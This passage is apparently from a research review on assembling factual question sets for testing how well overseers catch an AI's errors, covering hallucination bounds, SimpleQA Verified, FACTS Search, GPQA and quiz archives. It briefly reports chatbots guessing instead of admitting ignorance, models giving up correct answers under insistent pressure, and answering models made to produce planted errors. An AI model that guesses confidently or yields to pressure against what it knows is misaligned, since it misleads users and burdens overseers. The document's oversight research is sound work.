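Here *s* is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in its training data, and it is usually small after pretraining. With 100 million birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, so the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With one million statements the minimum falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 the right-hand side is negative, so it sets no minimum.

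The theorem uses the singleton rate to estimate how much the model has never seen, so it does not show that models fail on facts they saw once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, uses the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate the share missing from the training data. If many birthdays turn up only once in a large sample, many others probably did not turn up at all, and the model can only guess those. A model that perfectly remembered every fact it had seen once would still make these errors. The evidence that models also struggle with rare facts they *have* seen comes from experiments like the one by Kandpal and colleagues.

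The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training data. An experimenter who chooses obscure facts should see more errors than the theorem predicts.

Kalai and colleagues apply the bound only to base models, not to finished chatbots. A chatbot could avoid the errors by saying it does not know. They argue that chatbots often guess anyway because developers train them to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Chatbots that guess give an overseer more errors to catch.

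### What newer models have changed

Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match human accuracy on rare facts. Far smaller models have since done much better than that trend suggested.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether a model gets a question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but cannot recall it. To test storage, they gave the model all the text that precedes the fact in its Wikipedia article and checked whether the model could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two in reverse. For example, a model might have stored the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

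The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they still failed to recall 25–33% without *thinking* (intermediate reasoning produced before answering). This measure is strict because a model had to answer all four questions correctly in most attempts, so the error rate on any single question would be lower. For these models, popular and long-tail facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall. Rarity therefore still predicts errors, even though the model has usually stored the fact.

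Thinking let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. An experimenter who needs more errors could turn thinking off, but only if people will also use the model without it.

Reverse questions are another way to make obscure facts harder to recall, but they may not be as hard for an overseer as for the model answering them. In multiple-choice form, models recognized the right answer to a reverse question as readily as the answer to a direct one. A model acting as overseer also starts from a proposed answer, so it might recognize a correct answer that it could not have produced. Multiple-choice scores don't show whether it would also notice a wrong answer with no correct option beside it.

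The strongest models make very few errors when a question accepts more than one answer. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for obscure facts in web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from a training corpus. Their dataset, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. A model fails outright if it gives none of the recorded answers or adds a wrong one.

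| Model | Failed outright | Errors in 1,094 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | about 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7% | about 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.4% | about 59 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 24.3% | about 266 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 41.6% | about 455 |

These facts may be less obscure than the documents they came from. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported both answers, and one of their questions asks for Mother Teresa's birth date. Still, taking facts from obscure web pages does not guarantee that the answering model will make enough errors. To get more errors, an experimenter can use a weaker answering model, as the last two rows suggest, or look for facts that no encyclopedia repeats, although this makes the answer key harder to check.

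### Counting facts in open and secret corpora

To count how often a fact occurs, Kandpal and colleagues used software that links each mention of an entity (a person, place or thing) to a database entry, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They could then quickly look up how many documents mention any two entities together.

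The resulting counts are rough. In a manual check of 300 TriviaQA questions, each paired with one supposedly relevant document, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some of it, and the rest were irrelevant. Counting documents by subject alone was worse, and didn't predict accuracy at all for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Page views also measure only the subject, so they are probably a poor guide to the rarest facts.

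Infini-gram, a search tool released in 2024, made exact counts much faster. It sorts every position in a corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. It then finds the first and last occurrences and gets the count from the distance between them, which takes a fraction of a second even in a corpus of trillions of words. A 2025 successor, Infini-gram mini, compresses this sorted index to less than the size of the text.

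Both tools match exact wording. A search for "Halvern switched off its last gas street lamp in 1934" would miss the local history passage because the passage never gives the year. Experimenters can search for several short phrases and count the documents in which they occur together, but someone still has to read a sample of the results.

Developers of most leading models keep their corpora secret. Kandpal and colleagues estimated document counts for GPT-3 by scaling up those from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, to the size of GPT-3's corpus. They had some reason to expect this to work, because the ranking of TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents was very similar across five public corpora, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one large collection of English web text is therefore likely to be rare in another.

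The actual number of documents is much less certain. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, and Kandpal and colleagues discarded questions with none, so the correlations are weak evidence about facts that appear once or twice. Developers may also repeat good sources during training, or add licensed books and machine-written text that no public corpus contains. When the training corpus is secret, it is safer to sort facts into broad frequency groups than to give an exact count for each.

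An experimenter who needs accurate counts can use an answering model whose pretraining corpus is public, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. The table above shows that a recent OLMo version still makes plenty of errors.

An experimenter can also skip counting and run the answering model on every candidate question. This measures difficulty directly, but keeping only the apparent failures also selects for questions with faulty answer keys. Choosing facts by rarity avoids this problem because the experimenter picks them before seeing any answers, though some of the chosen questions will be easy.

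### FACTS Search: making an answer harder to look up

Even a rare fact may be easy to find with a search engine. FACTS Search, a companion to FACTS Parametric, tests how well models answer questions with a search tool, so Cheng and colleagues needed questions that one search would not settle. They built its 1,884 questions in four ways:

| Subset | Questions | Method | What one example asks for |
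|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions with no ready answer on the first page of search results | How many solo albums the owner of 2017's most followed Instagram account had released by then (two) |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Software took facts about obscure subjects from Wikipedia and replaced the subject with a description | The month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave orphan status to a drug known only by a database number (October) |
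| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini combined facts from several related Wikipedia articles | The sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years (5821) |
| KG Hops | 356 | Software followed links in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts | The earliest film by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*) |

Replacing a name with a description is the simplest of these methods to copy. In Cheng and colleagues' example, "What is the birthplace of John Lennon" becomes "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse". The answer stays the same, but anyone searching for it first has to work out who the spouse is. The replacement can also make a question ambiguous. Ono has married three times, so the new question has three possible answers instead of one.

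Three people independently checked every question and answer. They used Google to see whether the answer was correct, looked for other correct answers, and judged whether the answer was likely to change within five years. A question stayed only if all three approved it on every count. The team then removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. Because people had already checked the answers, this filter did not depend on provisional labels, unlike the filter for FACTS Parametric.

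Replacing names made the questions very hard at first. On the Wiki Two-Hop questions, the Gemini models available at the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. Newer models do much better. With search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the full set correctly and GPT-5 answered 77.7%. They declined some of the remaining questions and got about 12% and 13% of the full set wrong, respectively. If the 890 public questions are as hard as the full set, an overseer would have roughly 105 Gemini 3 Pro errors or 117 GPT-5 errors to catch.

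These errors are useful because many people now use chatbots that can search the web. An overseer with the same search tool could also find the answers, but would probably need several searches, since Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 per question and GPT-5 averaged 4.3. FACTS Search therefore suits overseers who have a search engine and limited time. Most FACTS Parametric questions would be too easy for them.

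Some subsets are much more realistic than others. Somebody might well want to know the first film a television writer worked on, but it is hard to imagine anyone needing the sum of three boxers' birth years. An error in that sum could also be a mistake in addition rather than a wrong birth year, so it would be better to ask for the birth years separately when testing whether overseers catch factual errors.

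### How many machine-written questions are sound?

A model can write thousands of questions in a day, but anyone using them to test oversight needs to know how many are faulty. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) split textbooks into blocks of fixed length and other documents at their section breaks. A model then listed topics in each piece and wrote a question, an answer and a justification for each topic. They used open textbooks to recreate six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and read 120 of the questions themselves. Of these, 111 were well formed and had correct answers. The textbook fully supported 104.

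That leaves a fault rate of 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. This may be tolerable for ranking models, but it can ruin a test of oversight. Suppose 15 of 200 questions have a wrong answer key, and the answering model gets those questions right but makes real errors on 19 of the others. The experimenter will count 34 errors, and a perfect overseer would appear to catch only 19 of them, or 56%.

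*YourBench* (2025) describes an open-source tool that also writes questions from documents supplied by the user. The writing model must quote the passage that supports each answer, and software discards the question if the quotation does not closely match the source. This catches invented quotations, but not genuine ones that fail to support the answer. Twenty trained annotators rated about 2,000 questions, each rated three times, and judged roughly 85% of them valid on average, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source.

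In the YourBench study, the variety of the questions depended heavily on which model wrote them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote valid questions 96% of the time, but they covered a narrow range of topics. Qwen2.5 32B wrote much more varied questions, with slightly lower validity. An experimenter who chooses a model only by its share of valid questions may end up with a narrow set.

Both projects also compared their questions with human-written ones by testing the same models on both sets. Majurski and Matuszek report a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings when several models wrote the questions. YourBench reproduced the ranking of models on seven MMLU subjects perfectly when it averaged across subjects, although the correlation for individual subjects was only about 0.3 to 0.4. These are good results for comparing models, but they are weak evidence that the answer keys are correct. If 10%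 of the keys were wrong at random, every model would lose roughly the same number of points and the ranking would barely change. Testing an overseer requires accurate keys because each of its verdicts is graded against the key for that question.

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) describes CHASE, a method that creates the question before the documents. A model first invents a question and answer, such as how a graduate student in New York can refuse a rent increase. It then writes several documents that contain parts of the answer, mixed with similar but irrelevant material. A second model checks that the documents include every part of the answer and no additional information that would belong in it. The team made 1,000 such items and then randomly removed half of those that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly twice, leaving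 671.

Search engines can't find the answers to CHASE's questions, because the documents exist nowhere else. The drawbacks are that nobody can check the answers against real-world facts, and that the answering model has to read the documents instead of relying on memory. CHASE is therefore closer to the hidden-passage tests described earlier, and is better suited to practice runs than to testing factual recall.

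Patel and colleagues found that the automatic grader agreed with the majority of three people on 91% of 100 responses. This suggests that the grading is reliable, but it doesn't show that the questions are sound, and the team accepts that some are probably ambiguous or have wrong answers. The separate checking steps seem worthwhile, because when they prompted a model to write harder maths problems without the CHASE procedure, 34 out of 100 had some fault.

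### Faults that automatic checks miss

Machine-written questions are often too easy. Majurski and Matuszek show one about the French navy that repeats nearly a whole sentence from the source, including the fortress's name, location and importance, and omits only the year. Longer questions were easier, perhaps because the extra detail helps the model recall the passage. Every model scored close to 100% on the set that GPT-4.1 mini wrote, and Majurski and Matuszek concede that their method is not yet suitable for testing the strongest models. A simple remedy is to remove every detail the question does not need, then have somebody check that it still has only one answer.

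An error in the source document is harder to notice. In ElephantBench, a page about Mother Teresa from a poetry website gives her birth date as 27 August 1910, while IMDb gives 26 August. She was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th. If an experimenter had sampled only the poetry site, they would have marked a model's correct answer of "26 August" wrong, and an overseer who accepted that answer would have appeared to miss an error.

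The opposite case, in which the answering model and the answer key share an error, is worse. Kalai and colleagues note that models can repeat errors from their training data. If the model learned a wrong date from the same page that supplied the answer key, the two will agree, and an overseer who knows the right date will seem to have raised a false alarm. This is especially likely with long-tail facts because few other documents contradict the mistake. To help avoid this, an experimenter could use Pan and colleagues' procedure for finding disagreements between documents to remove disputed facts instead of collecting them.

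The model that writes the questions can introduce errors of its own. It can write a question about a fact it didn't already know, and GPT-4o answered only 55% of the CHASE questions it had written. But models sometimes add things from memory, as Majurski and Matuszek saw o4-mini do. In another case, a textbook described a protective "oxide layer" on stainless steel, and the model's answer called it chromium oxide. They marked this as wrong because the text did not support it, although chemists would agree with the model. A false addition of this kind carries the same risk as a wrong silver label, since an answering model from the same family may share the mistake.

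A model that checks for other possible answers has a similar weakness, because it can miss an interpretation it has never encountered. Letting it search the web helps, and so does choosing a checker from a different model family than the question writer and the answering model. Neither precaution fully removes the weakness, because developers train their models on much of the same text. For ElephantBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions, graded the answers and took the test. It gave both recorded answers 45% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5, so it had no obvious advantage, but a smaller bias would not show up in that comparison.

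## Filtering existing public datasets

Published datasets already have both questions and answers, unlike search logs or documents, so the easiest way to build a test is to select suitable questions from an existing dataset.

With an existing public dataset, someone else has already paid the annotators, and the paper that introduced it usually explains where the questions came from and who checked them. Developers also publish their models' scores on well-known datasets, so an experimenter can estimate the number of errors in advance. If a model scores 72% on 1,000 questions, the overseer will have at most 280 errors to catch. Other researchers can run overseers on the same questions and compare results.

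These sets also become less useful after publication. Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not, and answers go out of date. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now need only months to max out tests that were meant to stay difficult for years. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be hard for AI.

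### From SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, with 4,326 short factual questions that annotators wrote to be difficult for GPT-4. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues, all at Google, describe how they reduced it to 1,000 questions. They report Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the questions left after each step.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
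|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Respect publishers' crawling choices | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
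| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all the filtering models solve | 1,000 | 55.6% |

F1 is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *b* is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. On the final set, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions, so its F1 is almost the same as its plain accuracy of 55.3%.

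Every SimpleQA question comes with at least two web addresses as references. Haas and colleagues filtered the questions so that no two shared an address, to keep one annotator's favourite pages from dominating the set. When several questions shared an address, they kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. If there was none, they chose one at random.

Many of the remaining questions were nearly the same. SimpleQA has 119 questions about the founding of different Colombian municipalities, or 2.7% of the set. Another eight ask about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven ask in which episode of *South Park* something happens. To find these groups, the team compared questions first by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and then by their shared words. For example, they kept a question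 about the municipality of Tipacoque and dropped those about Motavita and Turbo.

Repetition like this can badly distort a test of oversight. An overseer who suspects the answering model is unreliable on Colombian towns can reject all its founding dates without considering any of them. If most of the dates are wrong, the detection rate rises even though the overseer has made only one judgement. The usual confidence interval would also be too narrow, because it treats the errors as independent.

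The next step removed 809 questions because their source sites had used a robots.txt file to tell Google, OpenAI or Anthropic not to train on their pages. An obscure fact may appear on only a few sites, so keeping these questions could have put developers who respect such requests at a disadvantage. Fairness between developers matters much less in a test of overseers, so an experimenter could reasonably keep the questions. Judging from the change in F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered about 53% of the removed questions correctly, compared with 55% of those that stayed, so the removed questions were not much harder.

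Haas and colleagues then removed 637 questions to balance the types of answer and, where possible, the topics. Dates had made up 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers and people's names 24.1%. They now make up 22% and 20%, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI about its own runs of the benchmark.

### How cleaning changed the errors

For an oversight test, the three steps that dealt with doubtful answers matter most. The team used the original reference pages and several models with search to find sources that disagreed. When an answer was not a number, they corrected the answer key where they could and removed questions that were ambiguous or had more than one supported answer. They dropped a numeric question if the sources did not agree with SimpleQA's answer to within 5%.

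They then gave many of the remaining numeric answers an acceptable range. For example, SimpleQA gave the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019 as 8,282, and the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The size of the range depends on the question, and small counts still require an exact match. This step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 by 1.9 points without removing any questions, so about 20 of its apparent errors had been close enough to count as correct.

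The three steps raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 54.0% to 58.4%. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the model had about 560 apparent errors before the steps and 446 afterwards, so about one in five disappeared when the team removed a question or revised its answer. Some of these may have been real mistakes on questions with conflicting sources, but an experimenter could not have reliably scored an overseer on them.

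The last step made the set harder again by removing 73 questions that all the filtering models had solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered about 627 of the 1,073 questions correctly. If those included all 73, removing them would leave 554 correct answers out of 1,000, or 55.4%, close to the reported 55.6%. Its final score was about the same as its starting score, but the remaining errors were much more likely to be real.

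The team probably lost some good questions by selecting for difficulty at four steps before checking for conflicting sources. Suppose five questions share a source page and one has a wrong answer in the key. All three filtering models may appear to fail that question, so the team keeps it and drops the four sound ones. When the team later discovers the conflict, they remove that question too, leaving none of the five. If an experimenter is able to check every answer, it is better to do that before selecting for difficulty.

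The choice of filtering models may also have affected the comparison between developers. GPT-4o, one of the three filtering models, scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from the same family as another filtering model, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. All three declines were statistically significant. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored half a point higher, although the third filtering model was an older Gemini, so being related to a filtering model does not fully explain the changes.

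Like FACTS Parametric, SimpleQA Verified is suitable only for overseers without a search engine. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores when models can use tools.

### Pooling several datasets

Combining several datasets makes an experiment less dependent on the habits of any one group of annotators. However, the combined set also has the faults of each source, and some sources have many more than others.

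Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, drew 1,500 questions from four older sets: PopQA, NQ-Open, TriviaQA and EntityQuestions. The last contains simple questions about people, places and works. The team removed questions that were ambiguous, had several answers or might soon go out of date, and then removed duplicates across the sets. A model wrote two paraphrases and three false answers for each question, and a second model checked them.

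Two of the researchers later audited 690 questions by hand, 590 from the set of 1,500 and 100 from a related one. A question passed only if it was clear, its answer was correct and stable, the paraphrases kept its meaning, and the answers meant to be false were false.

| Source | Questions in the set of 1,500 | Audited | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 500 | 223 | 95 (43%) |
| EntityQuestions | 400 | 182 | 142 (78%) |
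| TriviaQA | 350 | 169 | 123 (73%) |
| NQ-Open | 250 | 116 | 97 (84%) |
| All | 1,500 | 690 | 457 (66%) |

A third of the questions failed even though they had passed automatic checks. PopQA had the lowest pass rate, possibly because its fixed templates produce questions such as what somebody's occupation is, and many people have had several occupations. Some failures may also be due to the added paraphrases or false answers, so the pass rates may understate the quality of the original questions.

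NQ-Open's high pass rate is surprising, because Min and colleagues found several answers for more than half of its questions. The earlier filters had probably removed many ambiguous questions. Min's annotators also applied a stricter test, since they searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer instead of just deciding whether a question looked clear. The two auditors initially disagreed about ambiguity on 23% of the questions, far more often than they disagreed about whether an answer was correct.

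Models also did worse on faulty questions. On a separate set of 300 questions, six externally hosted models were 21 percentage points more likely to answer both the original question and a paraphrase correctly if the question had passed the audit. An experimenter who collected these models' failures without an audit would therefore get a disproportionate number of faulty questions.

Dutta and colleagues, however, wanted to know what happens after a model abandons a correct answer, so they tested each model only on facts it got right in both wordings. They then told the model that a particular false answer was correct, repeated the claim with growing insistence, and finally appealed to an authority. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, accepted the false answer for 300 of the 313 facts it had known. The six larger models on outside servers did so in 4% to 22% of cases.

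This selection would defeat the purpose of a test in which overseers have to catch natural errors, since it discards every fact the answering model gets wrong. It is useful in three other situations:

- The overseer is a model, and the experimenter wants to know whether a persuasive argument can talk it out of something it knows.
- The answering model has to produce planted errors. If it knows the true answer, the experimenter can be fairly sure that a wrong one is deliberate.
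- The test needs more correct answers for measuring the false-alarm rate.

If the answering model gets both the question and a careful paraphrase wrong, the phrasing is less likely to have caused the error.

SuperGPQA (2025) pools graduate-level multiple-choice questions from 285 disciplines, many of them taken from existing exercises, and uses models' answers and experts' comments to filter out trivial or ambiguous ones. The range of subjects could help with recruiting, because a chemist and a lawyer, for example, can each check the answer key in their own field and act as a non-expert overseer in the other's. But the answer options give the overseer extra clues, so an experimenter who wants something closer to an ordinary chat would have to remove them and check that each question still has only one answer.

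### Quiz archives

Quiz organizers have written difficult questions with short answers for decades. Players give them a reason to avoid mistakes, and archives of these questions may also record each question's difficulty and why its answer is correct.

For *CRESOWLVE*, Ismayilzada, Cuomao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,789 questions across five difficulty levels from the archive of "What? Where? When?", a Russian game in which teams of six have 60 seconds to discuss each question. They used GPT-4o to filter out 295 that depended on a picture or object and 799 that relied too heavily on Russian language or culture. After the remaining questions were translated into English, three of the researchers reviewed them all and removed another 282, leaving 2,413.

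GPT-4o classified only 352 of these as mainly factual. The other 2,061 make up the benchmark itself and require a creative step as well as knowledge. One describes a gift that Thomas Jefferson received in Paris, made by French craftsmen from African materials. Two pieces are missing, perhaps because someone wanted to avoid embarrassing the representative of a young republic. The answer is the two kings from a chess set, but a model suggested chains and shackles, reasoning that someone had removed symbols of slavery.

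An overseer could have trouble rejecting the model's answer because it fits the clues reasonably well, but most people who hear "the two kings" would recognize that as the better answer. A good quiz answer is often much easier to recognize than to find, whereas a correct founding date looks no more convincing than a wrong one. These questions are therefore useful for studying whether overseers can judge an explanation, but the results may not apply to questions about plain facts.

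The 352 factual questions are better suited to a test of factual errors, but models do better on them. In English, the strongest model scored about 6 points higher on factual questions than on creative ones, and the largest gap for any model was 17 points. The two groups are also hard to separate. When two of the researchers classified a sample of 50 questions themselves, they agreed only moderately with each other and with GPT-4o.

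Exact-match scoring can mark correct quiz answers as wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, got 76.0% of the creative questions right in English when GPT-4o judged the answers, but only 51.3% when its wording had to match the answer key. If GPT-4o's judgments were right, exact matching would have marked roughly 500 correct answers as wrong.

Models may also have trained on a public archive that has been available for decades. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost 10 points higher in Russian than in English, so Ismayilzada and colleagues took 580 questions that it had answered correctly only in Russian and asked it to pick the original wording from a list that also contained altered versions. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had chosen the questions most likely to show memorization, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole archive, but it is strong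 evidence that the model had seen some of it. Translation may reduce the problem because the English wording is new, though a model that learned the answer in Russian may still give it in English.

### Which public sets still produce errors?

Leading models now make very few errors on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 difficult science questions from GPQA. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96% (*GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). That leaves about eight errors, too few to measure precisely how often overseers catch them.

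Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) leaves many more questions that models still get wrong. The highest score listed on AI Stats, a website that collects results published by developers, is 64.7%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview with tools in April 2026. About 80% of the questions require an exact answer, according to Epoch AI, and about 10% include an image. Many test reasoning more than factual knowledge. In HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half test reasoning and half test factual knowledge, so an experimenter interested in factual errors would want only the second half. Even on those questions, a non-expert overseer might only be able to guess.

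The questions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) are closer to those people ask chatbots at work. The dataset has 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the AI benchmarking company where the team works, publishes some of the questions and keeps others private.

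The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 57% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to 65% for Claude Fable 5 that August. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. But by November, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% accuracy on the harder version, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so publication does not seem to have made the public questions noticeably easier yet.

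The table compares these sets with the others discussed so far. In the last column, every answer that was not correct counts as an error, except for AA-Omniscience, where the published figures allow a better estimate.

| Question set | Public questions | Recent frontier score | Source and date | Errors to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | GPT-6 Astra, 96% | OpenAI, September 2026 | about 8 |
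| FACTS Parametric | 1,052 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 78.9% | The Aggregate Digest, March 2026 | up to 220 |
| CresOWLve, English | 2,061 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.0% | Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2026 | up to 490 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | Gemini 3 Pro, 72.1% | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | up to 280 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | part of the set | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | about 22 per 100 questions |
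| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Claude Mythos Preview, 64.7%, with tools | AI Stats, April 2026 | up to 880 |

Models still make enough errors for a reasonably precise test on every dataset except GPQA Diamond, although a current model would probably make fewer than the older scores suggest. The SimpleQA Verified score is especially old, and on that dataset Gemini 3 Pro scored more than 17 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

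As with FACTS Parametric, refusals can reduce the number of errors much further. AA-Omniscience's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and refusals do not affect it. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. Of the questions it doesn't get right, it answers only 11% wrongly and refuses or partially answers the rest. These figures imply that it gets about 59% of all the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. An experimenter who chose Gemini 4 Carbon for its net score would therefore have less than a quarter as many errors as one who chose Claude Fable 5.1.

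Refusal rates vary just as much on SimpleQA Verified. When Epoch AI asked the questions without instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that they were playing a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. It chose this instruction after trying nine on 12 models. The average refusal rate among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%.

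An experimenter can separate forced guesses from ordinary mistakes by asking each question with and without the instruction and recording which errors appear only with it. Comparing the overseer's detection rates on the two kinds of error would show whether forced guesses are easier to catch than the mistakes a user would see.

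## Having experts and annotators write new questions

Most of the factual datasets discussed so far suit only overseers who work from memory, because anyone with a search engine could look up the answers. Experts and annotators can write questions whose answers are harder to find, but this costs more than filtering an existing dataset. The expense makes sense when the overseer will have web access, when the test concerns a specialist field that public datasets barely cover, such as marine insurance, or when the experimenter has to be sure no model has trained on the questions. An existing dataset is usually enough for testing general knowledge when the overseer can't search the web.

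Paying writers each time a chatbot's answer doesn't match the answer key can encourage them to write ambiguous questions. A writer could ask when gas lighting "ended" in Halvern, enter 1951 in the answer key because of the decorative lamp at the town hall, and collect the payment when the chatbot answers 1934. The question would be useless for testing an overseer, who would have good reason to accept the chatbot's answer. GPQA, SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) each have a different defence against such questions.

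### GPQA: experts and non-experts try every question

David Rein and colleagues created GPQA in 2023 with oversight experiments in mind. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and each went through five stages:

1. An expert who had or was working towards a PhD in the field wrote a question with four answer options and explained the answer.
2. A second expert in the field answered the question and commented on it.
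3. The writer revised it.
4. Another expert answered the revised version.
5. Three skilled non-experts, whose training was in other fields, tried to answer it with unrestricted access to the web.

The main set has 448 questions. Experts answered 65% correctly, or 74% when leaving out clear mistakes they recognized afterwards. Non-experts answered 34% correctly, although they spent over 30 minutes per question on average, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Random guessing would give 25%. If people either knew the answer or guessed blindly, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts between 53% and 65%.

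This design measures the knowledge gap directly, because people who resemble the overseer and people who resemble the checker attempt the same questions. A dataset that only records which models failed doesn't show what an overseer would know. Bowman and colleagues, for example, learned only during their experiment that two participants could answer most of the questions without help. GPQA's non-experts also had time to search, so the measured gap is the one that remains after a serious attempt to find the answers.

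Question writers earned bonuses when expert validators answered correctly and when non-experts answered wrongly. A vague question would tend to lose the first bonus because the experts would choose different options, and an easy question would lose the second. Validators earned more for correct answers, which gave the non-experts a reason to keep searching. Without that incentive, their score of 34% could simply have meant that they gave up early.

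A writer could still do well by hiding a simple fact behind specialist vocabulary. A physicist might spend half an hour on the terms in a question that any chemist would understand immediately. If an overseer then missed an error, the miss would reflect their vocabulary more than their ability to weigh an answer. An experimenter who copies the scheme could ask the non-experts afterwards what stopped them.

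### The Diamond subset

*USA* (2026) describes three nested versions of GPQA, with 546, 448 and 198 questions. The smallest, GPQA Diamond, keeps only questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts answered wrongly. Its answer key is the most trustworthy of the three because both experts reached the recorded answer independently. If a recorded answer were wrong and both experts guessed at random, they would both choose it only one time in 16.

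*USA* gives 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond, but those scores are for the wider dataset. A question was included in Diamond only if most of the non-experts who tried it got it wrong, so no more than a third of their answers to these questions can have been right. Even the correct Diamond scores would somewhat exaggerate the gap between experts and non-experts, because they would come from the same answers used to select the questions. A new group of non-experts would probably do a little better.

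Testing three non-experts also shows only roughly how hard a single question is. If half of all such people could answer a question, at least two out of three would still fail it half the time. The average over hundreds of questions is much more reliable, so GPQA is good evidence of a gap for the set as a whole and weaker evidence for each question.

The gap has also changed over time. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, which put it between the non-experts and the experts, as sandwiching requires. Leading models now answer nearly all Diamond questions correctly, so the expert validators are no longer stronger than the models. Search engines now also show AI-written answers, so a non-expert repeating the original task might find the solution at the top of the page. Experimenters who reuse the questions should remeasure non-experts' accuracy with the tools that the overseers will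 have.

### SimpleQA: a second person answers without seeing the first answer

OpenAI used a cheaper procedure for SimpleQA. It hired people to browse the web and write short factual questions, each with a link to a page that supported the answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Questions had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The answer could not change over time, and writers could not meet this rule by adding "as of 2023". A question about a television character's partner, for example, had to name a particular season if the partner might change in the next one.

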